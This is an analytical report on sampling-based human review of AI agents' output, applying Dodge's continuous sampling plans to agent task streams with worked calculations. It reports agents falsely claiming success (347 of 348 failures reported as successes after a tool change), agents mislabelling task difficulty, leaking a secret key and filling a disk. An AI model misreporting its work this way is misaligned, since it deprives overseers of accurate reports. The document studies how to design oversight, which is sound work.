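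The reviewer's independence also matters. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involve anyone other than the author, who is usually the person who gave the agent the task. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing her own work if the agent is only a tool. She knows what she asked for but is unlikely to notice if the request was wrong. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that even small teams with dozens of agent pull requests kept just one person involved. Many teams would therefore have to find a second reviewer to get an independent review.

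*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests testing reviewers by planting known flaws in the work. US airport security does this by adding fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. No AI company had published such a test of its human reviewers by November 2026. The share of planted flaws that reviewers miss would show how far a plan's real limit exceeds the calculated one. The planted tasks should not count as defects or towards the 50 clean tasks, because they don't measure the agent's work.

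Some checks end without a clear answer. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* includes a third outcome, "inconclusive", for these cases. CSP-1 has only two outcomes, so the safe choice is to count an unclear task as defective. CSP-1 also assumes that the reviewer reaches a verdict before the next task comes up. A later section covers late verdicts.

### Whether release waits

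Dodge's limit depends on correcting errors before release, so the selected tenth of tasks has to wait for review in the sampling phase, and every task does in screening. The wait can include several rounds of changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than human-written code.

If a company released all output immediately and reviewed it afterwards, defects would do harm until someone found and fixed them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours.

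Reviewing an action after it has happened can't correct errors if the action is irreversible, such as sending a payment or permanently deleting a file. The released error rate then equals the agent's own, however much the reviewer checks. An agent with a 10% error rate would release 10% defects under the running plan, not 0.44%. The reviewer could still find out that the agent was unreliable and stop it, but the AOQL would no longer apply.

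A reviewer can check an agent's proposal instead of its action. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory measurements, each of which leaves a crater in the sample. The agent had to propose a complete measurement plan and wait for a person to approve it. The plan changed in important ways over twelve turns of discussion. For example, one setting would have locked out every position registered for measurement.

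If the units are proposals, defects can again be corrected, so CSP-1 can work. But during the sampling phase, an average of nine bad proposals would still go through before the reviewer caught one. A shop might accept nine wrong refunds, but probably not nine deleted databases. For actions that are irreversible and severe, the company should either review every proposal, as ASTM allows for critical defects, or bar the agent from taking those actions.

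### Which agents are good enough

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "80% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The model therefore fails 20% of tasks of that length. The table shows how long the running plan would keep an agent with this failure rate in full review, compared with agents that fail less often (own calculation).

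| Error rate | Tasks until 50 in a row are clean, on average | Time at 500 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87 | about a day |
| 5% | 240 | half a week |
| 10% | 1,930 | four weeks |
| 15% | 22,500 | 45 weeks |
| 20% | 350,000 | over 13 years |

When 20% of tasks are defective, the plan effectively never leaves full review. A different plan wouldn't help much, because a reviewer who can't tell in advance which tasks are defective has to check at least 89% of them to keep released defects at or below 2.16%. With a clearance number of 5, the reviewer would reach the sampling phase after about 10 tasks on average, but the AOQL would be about 18% (own calculation).

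An agent that reports that it couldn't finish a task fails the test, but it hasn't delivered defective work. The error rate among tasks that it presents as complete may therefore be lower than 20%.

In He and colleagues' study of real projects, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. But AI-authored pull requests were merged as often as others, so the 15% that weren't merged is not a measure of the agents' errors.

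Better evidence exists on which kinds of work are more likely to pass review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests and found that merge rates were highest for documentation, build updates and the set-up of automated testing, and lowest for bug fixes and performance improvements. *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (2026) tested a system that copies entries from technical specifications and writes new test cases. The system copied every entry correctly in every run, but on one platform AI reviewers passed about 80% of the new test cases.

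Copying data between formats is therefore the strongest candidate for the running plan, which saves most of the review work only when the error rate is about 2% or lower. Documentation and build updates are also plausible candidates, but a high merge rate doesn't prove that their error rates are low enough. Writing new test cases looks unsuitable if the AI reviewers judged those cases correctly.

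Short tasks are also more promising than long ones. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of work, it would fail on 2% of tasks about one-eleventh as long as its 80% horizon. For a model with an 80% horizon of two hours, those are tasks that take a person about 11 minutes (own calculation). This is a rough guide, because some short tasks are difficult for reasons other than length.

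None of these studies measured an error rate below 2% for agents in everyday use, so a company would first have to test agents on its own tasks. At 50 checks a week, the reviewer would need three weeks for each type of task to collect the 149 error-free results needed to show a rate below 2%.

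## Mixed tasks in one agent stream

An agent that writes documentation one hour and repairs a payment system the next doesn't have a single error rate. If the tasks are mixed at random, a continuous sampling plan's average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) still holds for the stream as a whole, but not for each kind of task in it. The warning in tianpan.co's essay that mixing workflows with different defect rates in one lot "destroys the statistics" is therefore only partly true for continuous sampling.

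Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 15%. If the type of each task is random and independent of the others, every task has the same chance of being defective:

p = 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15% = 1.95%.

Defects are then also independent, so the stream is in statistical control and Dodge's formulas apply. Under the running plan (i = 50, f = 1/10), the reviewer checks 22.9% of the tasks, and 1.50% of the released work is defective, below the limit of 2.16%.

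However, she skips 77% of the hard tasks as well as 77% of the easy ones. As a result, 0.4% of the easy tasks and 11.6% of the hard ones go out defective (own calculation). Even when the plan is working as designed, someone who gives the agent only hard tasks would receive a defective result more than once in nine tasks.

The smaller a class of tasks is, the higher its defect rate can be while the average for the whole stream stays within the limit. If a class makes up a tenth of the stream and everything else is clean, up to 21.6% of its released tasks can be defective without breaking the limit. If a class makes up 1% of the stream and the agent gets every one of these tasks wrong, 84% of them go out defective, but the defect rate for the whole stream is only 0.84% (own calculation).

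### A plan for each class

The company can instead give each class its own plan and its own count of clean tasks, much as Australia's agriculture department sets inspection rates for each import pathway. The table compares the two approaches over 1,000 tasks, or two weeks of work (own calculation).

| | One plan for all tasks | One plan per class |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks reviewed, of 900 | 206 | 112 |
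| Hard tasks reviewed, of 100 | 23 | over 99 |
| Share of all tasks reviewed | 22.9% | 21.2% |
| Easy defects released, of 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Hard defects released, of 15 | 11.6 | 0.04 |
| Share of released work that is defective | 1.50% | 0.40% |

With separate plans, the reviewer does slightly less work and releases about a quarter as many defects. At an error rate of 15% and 50 hard tasks a week, it would take her nearly nine years on average to see 50 clean hard tasks in a row, so the hard class stays under almost full review. Like separate plans for importers, separate plans for easy and hard tasks direct reviews to where defects are most common. An error in a hard task also no longer sends her back to checking every easy one.

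Most of the gain comes from knowing which tasks are hard. If the reviewer used her 50 weekly checks on the 50 hard tasks and none on easy ones, only 0.45% of the released work would be defective (own calculation). But she wouldn't notice if the agent got worse at easy tasks. Under separate plans she also checks about 56 easy tasks a week, mainly to guard against that.

If the classes have similar error rates, separating them achieves little. For two equally large classes with error rates of 1% and 3%, separate plans review 24.6% of the tasks and release output with a 1.42% defect rate, compared with 23.4% and 1.53% for a single plan. If error rates are high throughout the stream, separate plans can release more defects than a single plan. With error rates of 4% and 16%, a single plan reviews nearly every task and releases output with a 0.4% defect rate. Separate plans allow sampling of the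 better class, so they review only 73% of the tasks and the defect rate rises to 1.1% (own calculation).

### If the hard tasks arrive together

Tasks rarely arrive in random order in real work. A team replacing an old system might give the agent 100 hard tasks in a row, and a reviewer who uses one plan for all tasks might be in the sampling phase when they arrive.

The block contains 15 defects on average. Each task has a chance of f·p = 1.5% of being both checked and defective, so the chance that she catches nothing in the whole block is 0.985¹⁰⁰, or 22%. The average number of defects released before her first catch is

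(1 − f)/f × [1 − (1 − f·p)¹⁰⁰] = 9 × 0.78 ≈ 7.

Once she finds a defect, she checks the rest of the block and catches the other 8 or so. If she finds none, about 14 defects go out (own calculation).

When the same 100 tasks were scattered through the stream, 11.6 defects went out. Fewer go out when the tasks come in a block, because finding the first defect leads the reviewer to the others, as it did with bursts. But the block's 7 defects go out within a day, probably to the same team. The reviewer then has to check about 57 of the easy tasks that follow, almost all of them sound, before she can return to sampling. Because the error rate changes with the type of work, the stream is also no longer in statistical control, and the limit of 2.16% isn't guaranteed.

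*MIL-STD-1916* allows an inspector to sample only while all units have the same configuration and come from stable conditions. She returns to full inspection if that changes or if production stops for more than three operating days. Under this rule, the reviewer would check all 100 hard tasks and release none of the 15 defects. However, if an agent switched between types of work every few minutes, the reviewer could never start sampling unless each type had its own plan.

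### How much agents' results differ

The error rates in the example are invented, and none of the studies below found an agent with an error rate as low as 0.5%. The studies do show that results differ greatly from task to task.

Longer tasks fail more often. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. On the benchmark's first version, where the median task takes about two minutes, leading agents complete 79% to 83%. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on phone apps, found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 43.6% on the shortest tasks to 31.4% on those that need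 six to ten steps and 14.1% on longer ones. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents' average score for completed goals fell from 90.4% to 46.8% as the workload grew. Anthropic (2026) saw the same trend in everyday use of its Claude models, though it relied on Claude to judge whether a task had succeeded.

Length alone is still a poor basis for light review. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) models the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

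1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by March 2026, h was about 12 hours, but the length for 80% success was only about an hour. On this curve, the failure rate drops to 2% only for tasks that take a person about a minute (own calculation). Even that is doubtful, because models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy and the curve fits badly there.

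Tasks of the same length can also have very different error rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A class containing all these tasks would have an error rate of about half, even though some of them might hardly need review. If the same kind of task recurs, a company can find out which third it belongs to, but only with many results. Even eight successes out of eight are consistent with a failure rate as high as 31% (own calculation, at 95% confidence).

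For code, the type of task matters a lot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 closed pull requests by five agents. Each pull request had at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator.

| Type of pull request | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Routine chores | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
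| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

The agents also had different strengths. Maintainers merged 83.0% of the bug fixes by OpenAI's Codex but only 45.6% of those by Devin, while all five agents did about equally well on documentation. In *APPSim-Bench*, a different model led at each of the three task lengths. A class should therefore specify the agent as well as the type of task, which creates many more classes.

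Merge rates, already a doubtful measure of error rates, also vary between studies. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an overall merge rate of 45% for GitHub Copilot, while Pinna and colleagues report 68%. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) also found that performance work does worse, with 36.5% of those pull requests rejected compared with 22.7% of others. But maintainers may not have measured performance before deciding. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that they decided on agents' performance fixes quickly and mostly gave no reason. One project owner merged a fix after four minutes without a comment. When the researchers re-ran fixes that maintainers had rejected, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. A high merge rate for documentation could likewise mean that reviewers read it less carefully.

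### Who assigns the class

A company has to assign each task to a class before anyone knows whether its output is defective. Suppose the error rate for easy tasks is 5%, and a reviewer reclassifies an easy task as hard whenever she finds a defect in it. No defects are then ever recorded for easy tasks. Once she reached the sampling phase, she would stay there and release 4.5% defects, instead of the 2.05% the plan would allow at this error rate (own calculation).

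The agent under review shouldn't choose the class either. In the earlier example, if it labelled half of its hard tasks as easy, the reviewer would do about the same amount of work, but released defects would rise from 0.40% to 0.99% (own calculation). This could happen without any dishonesty, because an agent that overlooks what makes a task hard may both mislabel it and get it wrong.

The number of steps an agent took is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the agent's own behaviour partly determines it. Step counts do rise with difficulty: *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 agents it studied took more steps on harder tasks. Longer runs can also fail more often. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent using a DeepSeek model succeeded in 88.7% of its runs of up to 20 actions on one benchmark, but in only 6.9% of its runs of 61 to 100.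 However, *SkillHorizon* reports that agents increasingly gave up with much of their work and tool-use allowance left, and a class of short runs would include these failures. An estimate of how long the task would take a person, made when someone assigns it, avoids this problem.

Meta has a system with suitable classes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that works from "runbooks", each a preset prompt for one type of change, such as removing unused code, so the class is fixed before the agent starts. A runbook's changes can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook caused no production incidents, people rejected or reversed few of its changes, and there were enough changes to judge by. Each change must also pass automated checks. Meta caps how many changes a runbook can put into use each day without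 human review, and permanently bars some runbooks from skipping review because they have caused incidents or work on sensitive code.

This resembles a clearance number, though it partly counts days instead of consecutive clean units. Adams and colleagues report that changes the system reviews are reversed a third as often as other changes and cause incidents a fiftieth as often. This is weak evidence for the quality of the automated review, because the system selects low-risk changes.

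Meta's system also uses a risk score that a separate model calculates for each change. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a score could predict ordinary defects equally well in a stream with a 2% error rate. With one running plan for the flagged tenth and another for the rest, a reviewer would still check about 23% of the tasks, but released defects would fall from 1.53% to 0.70% (own calculation). Sorting tasks by risk could therefore help a company considerably even if the sorting is imperfect.

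### Twenty classes

Each additional class must qualify separately to leave full review. The table shows how many weeks this takes on average under the running plan (own calculation).

| Tasks per week in the class | Error rate 1% | Error rate 2% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 48 |
| 1 | 65 | 87 | 240 |

Suppose a company divides the agent's 500 weekly tasks into 20 classes, 5 with 85 tasks a week and 15 with 5. If every class has an error rate of 1%, the first screening phases take about 1,300 reviews in total, compared with 65 for a single plan. At 50 reviews a week, they take the reviewer half a year. Three quarters of that time goes to the small classes, which make up only 15% of the work. In the long run, she checks 15.5% of the tasks either way, so the company gains nothing from the division unless the classes differ.

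The reviewer also has to detect a decline in quality separately under each plan. If all 20 classes got worse during their sampling phases, about 9 defects would go out in each class before the reviewer noticed, or about 180 in total.

The company could give small classes a lower clearance number. With i = 10 and f = 56%, the AOQL is still 2.16%, and a class with 5 tasks a week reaches the sampling phase in about two weeks instead of 13. But the reviewer then checks more than half of the tasks in that phase. Over the first year, at an error rate of 1%, she would check about 156 of the class's 260 tasks, compared with 94 under the running plan (own calculation).

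Merging the 15 small classes takes less reviewing. Together they have 75 tasks a week and would usually qualify within a week. But if one class had an error rate of 15%, about 11.6% of its tasks would again go out defective, unnoticed among the output of the other 14. It therefore makes sense to merge only small classes that the company expects to have similar error rates, and to keep the doubtful ones under full review.

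In practice, there are far more than 20 possible classes. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks in conversations with Claude, and the ten most common made up only 24% of the total. Among businesses that connect to Claude through their own software, the top ten made up 32%. If the agent's 500 weekly tasks were spread as widely as the conversations, a typical task outside the top ten would come up once every eight weeks and take more than seven years to come up 50 times (own calculation). A single company's agents probably do fewer kinds of work, but the company would still have to group them into a few broad classes.

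### Typing errors and deleted databases

Under the AOQL, a typing error and a deleted database each count as one defect. At the running plan's limit, an agent that does 500 tasks a week releases about 11 defects a week. If one in 50 of those were a deleted database, the company would lose a database about every five weeks while the plan still met its guarantee.

One remedy is to set a separate limit for each level of severity. A manual by DPSC, a purchasing arm of the US military, describes separate quality limits for major and minor defects, but recommends the same sample size for both because that is less confusing. A reviewer could likewise read each selected task once and keep two counts. The tolerable rates in tianpan.co's essay are 4% for cosmetic faults and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. If these were AOQLs and f were 1/10, the reviewer would need 27 tasks in a row without a cosmetic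 fault, but 1,100 refund decisions in a row without an error (own calculation). An agent that handles 20 refunds a week would take more than a year to reach that number.

For the worst defects, no realistic run of clean tasks is long enough to justify reviewing only a sample. Suppose a deleted database loses the company 50,000 minutes of work and a review takes 5 minutes. By Deming's rule, the company should review every task unless fewer than one in 10,000 ends in such a loss. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tasks in a row without one, or 60 weeks of the agent's entire output (own calculation). It is simpler to put tasks that could cause such a loss in a class that is always reviewed.

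Before reviewing tasks, a reviewer can sort them by the worst that could happen, for example by whether the agent has permission to delete data or send money. She can't sort them by the severity of their defects until she has reviewed them. If 10 of the 500 weekly tasks fall into the high-risk group, reviewing them takes a fifth of her time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) makes a similar case for matching review to risk. A high-risk code change may need independent analysis, tests written by people and a limited trial release, while a change to documentation may need far less.

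Military specifications apply this idea to the characteristics of each item as well as to types of item. Under *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, inspectors check every item for critical characteristics and only a sample for the rest. *MIL-STD-1916* requires the manufacturer to automate the check for critical characteristics or make the process fail-safe, and then to verify the check by sampling at the strictest of its seven levels. *MIL-DTL-18714F (OS)* follows this arrangement, with level IV for major characteristics and level II for minor ones.

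An always-reviewed class isn't enough, because routine tasks can also do serious damage. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent could successfully upload a project to a code-sharing site but expose a secret access key stored in one of the files. Another agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. A company that sorted tasks by type would probably have given both a light sampling plan. An automated scan for exposed keys can run on every task, including those that no person reads. If it finds one, the steps that *MIL-STD-1916* prescribes for a critical defect are a sensible model: stop delivery, tell the customer, find and correct the cause, and check every unit still available.

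## Shared errors, late verdicts and model changes in agent streams

Using a separate plan for each class of tasks deals with differences in difficulty. Within a class, Dodge's limit still holds only if one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Researchers have found several ways in which agents' errors depend on each other, but only those that affect the order in which defects arrive can weaken the limit.

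### Agents that fail on the same tasks

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choice would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

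Different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that agents share errors. In its main experiment, pairs of agents were given 6,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy. The first agent passed its work to the second, and fixed program code scored the results. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%. That share fell only to 79% when the second agent ran on another company's model. Passing on bad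 work doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the share was still 83% in a smaller test where agents with the same model never saw each other's output.

These three studies compare different models or agents on the same task. A stream normally contains each task only once, so this kind of dependence doesn't by itself make defects cluster. Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between successive tasks, which was at most 0.055. A correlation of 0.055 would raise the running plan's average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) from 2.16% to about 2.22% in the Markov model of bursts (own calculation).

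This is reassuring, but the tasks arrived in effectively random order and the agents' settings never changed. Real work often brings similar tasks together. If ten agents running the same model each get a version of the same problem, a shared weakness can produce ten defects in a row.

The overlap matters more if an AI agent does the reviewing. In the same-model pairs, the second agent also failed on 92% of the tasks the first got wrong. If an AI reviewer recognised only the 8% of errors it would have avoided itself, an agent with a 10% error rate would appear to have a rate of 0.8%. Under the running plan (i = 50, f = 1/10), the reviewer would check 14% of the tasks, and 9.9% of the released work would be defective (own calculation).

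That case is pessimistic because checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and the experiment used small models that failed more than a third of the tasks. But Kim and colleagues found the same tendency when one model graded others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

Choosing an AI reviewer from a different provider is a weak safeguard against shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that counting providers or model families can overstate how independent the models are. A company can get better evidence by testing the AI reviewer with planted flaws, as it would test a human reviewer.

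### Errors that carry over to later tasks

Many agents keep notes, scripts or records of past tasks and consult them later. A mistake in this memory can affect several later tasks, and this dependence between tasks makes defects cluster.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in an agent's stored records can spread to later tasks. *StateWise* (2026) isolated the effect in 150 test cases by changing only one memory record. One wrong record substantially reduced task completion and led to unsafe actions. Deleting it reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed. Deletion may also come too late. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an error can influence new work and then enter a new memory entry based on that work.

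*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent completed in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. An AI judge attributed 52% of these failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. In 20% of cases the item was wrong, and in most of the others the agent misused a valid item or applied it where it didn't belong.

Even a correct memory can cause a burst of defects if a tool changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested six models in 12,624 trials with a calendar, a task list and an email program. In one case, the calendar renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had previously used the old name did so again, although the tool's current description listed the new one. The calendar accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent reported success.

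The table shows how often agents completed the final task.

| Tool's documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task, tool unchanged | Earlier task, tool since changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

With complete documentation, agents reported 347 of 348 failures as successes. The problem grew with the number of earlier tasks, and telling the agent about the update barely helped. Having the agent check the stored result helped but more than doubled the number of model calls.

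This is awkward for a continuous sampling plan, because the successful tasks that let the reviewer check less also make the agent vulnerable to a change. If every task used the changed tool and 77% then failed, about 9 defects would go out before she caught one, as in any other breakdown. The plan would limit the damage, provided she recognised the defect in a task the agent had reported as complete.

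A model's errors can also affect its later steps in the same conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more mistakes, and hiding older parts of the conversation reduced the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer removes this effect. It can carry over from one task to another only if the agent does both in the same conversation, so starting a new conversation for each task is a simple precaution.

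Recurring mistakes don't always come in bursts. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a run of 500 tasks in which an agent failed 142 times. Although the system added a lesson after each failure, 115 of the failures resembled at least one later failure, which shows a persistent weakness. If the tasks that expose such a weakness are spread randomly through the stream, Dodge's limit still holds.

### One fault that affects every agent

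Agents that share a model, a prompt or a tool can also get worse at the same time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three cases from March and April 2026. The company reduced its coding agent's default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. A bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions until 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, then removed it four days later after a test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models.

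The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find its cause. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the company at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation.

The running plan would handle a mild shared fault well but wouldn't identify it. Suppose the short-answer instruction raised an agent's error rate from 2% to 5% for four days, or 400 tasks. During the sampling phase, the reviewer would have an 87% chance of finding a defect in those tasks, but she would have a 55% chance even if nothing had changed (own calculation). Finding one would send her back to full inspection without telling her whether the agent had got worse. If the change lasted, these returns to full inspection would be enough to keep released defects below the limit, since the plan releases 2.05% at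 a steady 5% error rate.

Faults in tools can be more severe. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in simulated workplaces with and without added problems. Faults in the environment raised the share of runs in which the agent falsely claimed success from 27% to 40%, and a combination of problems raised it to 61%. A broken tool can therefore cause defects for every agent that uses it, while many of those agents report success.

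Shared faults complicate the choice between one plan for all agents and a separate plan for each. If a tool that ten agents share breaks during their sampling phases and every task fails, about 90 defects get through under ten separate plans, compared with about 9 under a single plan. But under a single plan, the reviewer has to check all ten agents' work even when only one has broken. A sensible compromise keeps separate plans but returns every agent to full inspection when a defect has a cause they might share.

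### Many agents at once

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. ASTM (2021) assumes a single order of production. Parallel agents have no such order, so a company has to choose one, and its choice affects the result.

Suppose 100 agents start at the same time. Ninety have easy tasks with a 0.5% error rate, and ten have hard tasks with a 15% error rate that take all day. If the reviewer counts tasks as they finish, the first 50 are all easy, and she has a 78% chance of finding no defects and moving straight to sampling, compared with 37% if the tasks arrived in random order (own calculation). If she does move to sampling, the first hard tasks arrive just after she has started to check less.

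Counting tasks in the order they were assigned avoids this problem, as long as the assignments are mixed. But a slow task then delays the count for all later tasks. Separate plans for easy and hard tasks avoid both problems.

When agents work in parallel, more output also goes out before a reviewer reaches a verdict. If each agent completes 100 tasks a day and a review takes a day, ten agents complete 1,000 more tasks before the verdict.

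### A verdict that comes 500 tasks late

Dodge's formulas assume that the reviewer judges each task before the next one comes up. *Smart Active Sampling to enhance Quality Assurance Efficiency* (2022) notes that when manufacturers inspect parts away from the production line, the delay may prolong a period of low quality. *The Impact of Inspection Delay on Process and Inspection Lot Sizing* measures the delay as the number of units produced between an inspection and its result, which is also the useful measure for agent output.

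A backlog is one likely cause of late verdicts. At an error rate of 1%, the running plan requires 78 checks a week on average, but the reviewer in the example can do only 50. If the agent doesn't slow down, the backlog grows by 28 checks a week and after two months amounts to more than four weeks of her work (own calculation).

Suppose each verdict comes 500 tasks, or one week, late. In the sampling phase, the reviewer holds back the tasks she has selected and releases the rest. By the time she learns that a selected task is defective, the agent has completed 500 more tasks under sampling. She then starts full inspection and holds every task until she has reviewed it. Once she has found 50 clean tasks in a row, she resumes sampling with the task right after them.

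A cycle now has u tasks in screening, v tasks in sampling up to the defect she catches, and another 500 before she learns of it. As before, 1/f − 1 defects get out before the one she catches. Of the next 500 tasks, a share p is defective and she skips a share 1 − f, so another 500p(1 − f) defects get out. The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is therefore

AOQ = (1/f − 1 + 500p(1 − f))/(u + v + 500).

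At an error rate of 2%, the delay raises the average outgoing quality (AOQ) from 1.53% to 1.66%, or 18 defects in 1,087 tasks. At 10%, it raises the AOQ from 0.44% to 2.1%. Another 500 tasks in the sampling phase make little difference with a good agent, which already spends most of its time there. With a bad agent, the delay extends the sampling phase from about 100 tasks to 600 before the reviewer returns to full inspection.

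The table gives the running plan's limit for different delays (own calculation). The last column assumes that every task starts to fail during the sampling phase.

| Verdict comes late by | Highest AOQ | Error rate at which it occurs | Defects released before full inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tasks | 2.16% | 4.1% | 9 |
| 100 tasks (a day) | 2.5% | 4.8% | 99 |
| 500 tasks (a week) | 3.5% | 6.3% | 459 |
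| 2,000 tasks (four weeks) | 5.2% | 8.1% | 1,809 |

A week's delay raises the limit by about two thirds but makes a total breakdown 50 times as harmful, so the company should worry more about sudden failures than about the average. It could ask reviewers to judge sampled tasks before any other work, or it could pause the agent when too many verdicts are outstanding.

The formula applies to delays in reviewing. Holding a task back doesn't help if its fault appears only after a week of use, as with a program that fails on the first of the month. The reviewer will pass the task, and the fault will be corrected only after it has caused harm.

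### Going back over released work

When a late verdict reveals a defect, the reviewer can go back and review the tasks that followed the defective one, in order and including those already released, until she finds 50 clean ones in a row. She would have checked the same tasks if the verdict had been immediate, so the share of work that stays defective is again at most 2.16% under statistical control.

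At a 2% error rate, this takes about 87 reviews, as many as an ordinary screening phase. After a total breakdown, she has to go through all 500 tasks. She has already sampled about 50 of them, and reviewing the other 450 would take nine weeks. In the meantime, people may have relied on the faulty work, and some of it can't be undone. The remedy therefore limits the defects that remain after correction, but not the defects that people receive before it.

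Defects may also have gone out before the one she caught. Going back to the last clean task in her sample, as ASTM requires for critical defects, takes about 9 extra reviews. If every task had begun to fail, these reviews would catch nearly all the earlier defects. If the error rate had jumped to 20%, they would catch on average about 2 of the 9 earlier defects. Going back over the last 100 tasks would catch about 8 (own calculation), but it takes 90 reviews, which would find about one more defect if the agent had a steady error rate of 1%.

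Manufacturers face a related choice when they decide how often to inspect. *Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum Diagnosis Interval* (2008) describes it as a trade-off between the cost of frequent inspection and the number of items they may have to reject if they inspect less often.

Searching an agent's past output by cause often takes less work than searching it by date. If the reviewer finds a calendar event without participants, a simple query can list every other event with the same fault, whichever agent created it. She needs to go back through the tasks one by one only if she can't find a cause or can't search for it.

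### A new model starts from zero

Fifty clean tasks are evidence about the agent that did them. If the company changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has a new process with an unknown error rate. The new agent should therefore start in full inspection with a count of zero, as under *MIL-STD-1916*.

The old record is still useful for choosing tests. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures in 347 test environments and found that related agents, such as those using successive versions of the same model, share more kinds of failure than unrelated ones. A company can test a new version on the tasks that the old one got wrong, but success on those tasks is little evidence that the new version avoids new kinds of error.

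Restarting the count helps more when the agent changes often. Without a restart, a jump in the error rate lets through at most about 8 more defects than the AOQL allows, by Hillier's measure. If the company changes models every 13 weeks, that is 8 extra defects in 6,500 tasks, or 0.12%. If it changes something every week, the extra defects could reach 1.6% of the work (own calculation). A restart also helps when verdicts are late, because without one, hundreds of defective tasks could go out before the first verdict on the new agent.

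Models changed often in 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites Anthropic's reports or announcements for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 in April, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. The list is probably incomplete, so a company that adopted every new model would have had each one for at most about 13 weeks on average.

The table shows how much of that time the reviewer would need for the first screening phase at 50 checks a week (own calculation).

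| What has to qualify | Reviews needed, on average | Time at 50 reviews a week | Share of 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, error rate 1% | 65 | 1.3 weeks | 10% |
| One plan, error rate 2% | 87 | 1.7 weeks | 13% |
| One plan, error rate 5% | 240 | 4.8 weeks | 37% |
| Twenty classes, error rate 1% each | 1,300 | 26 weeks | 200% |

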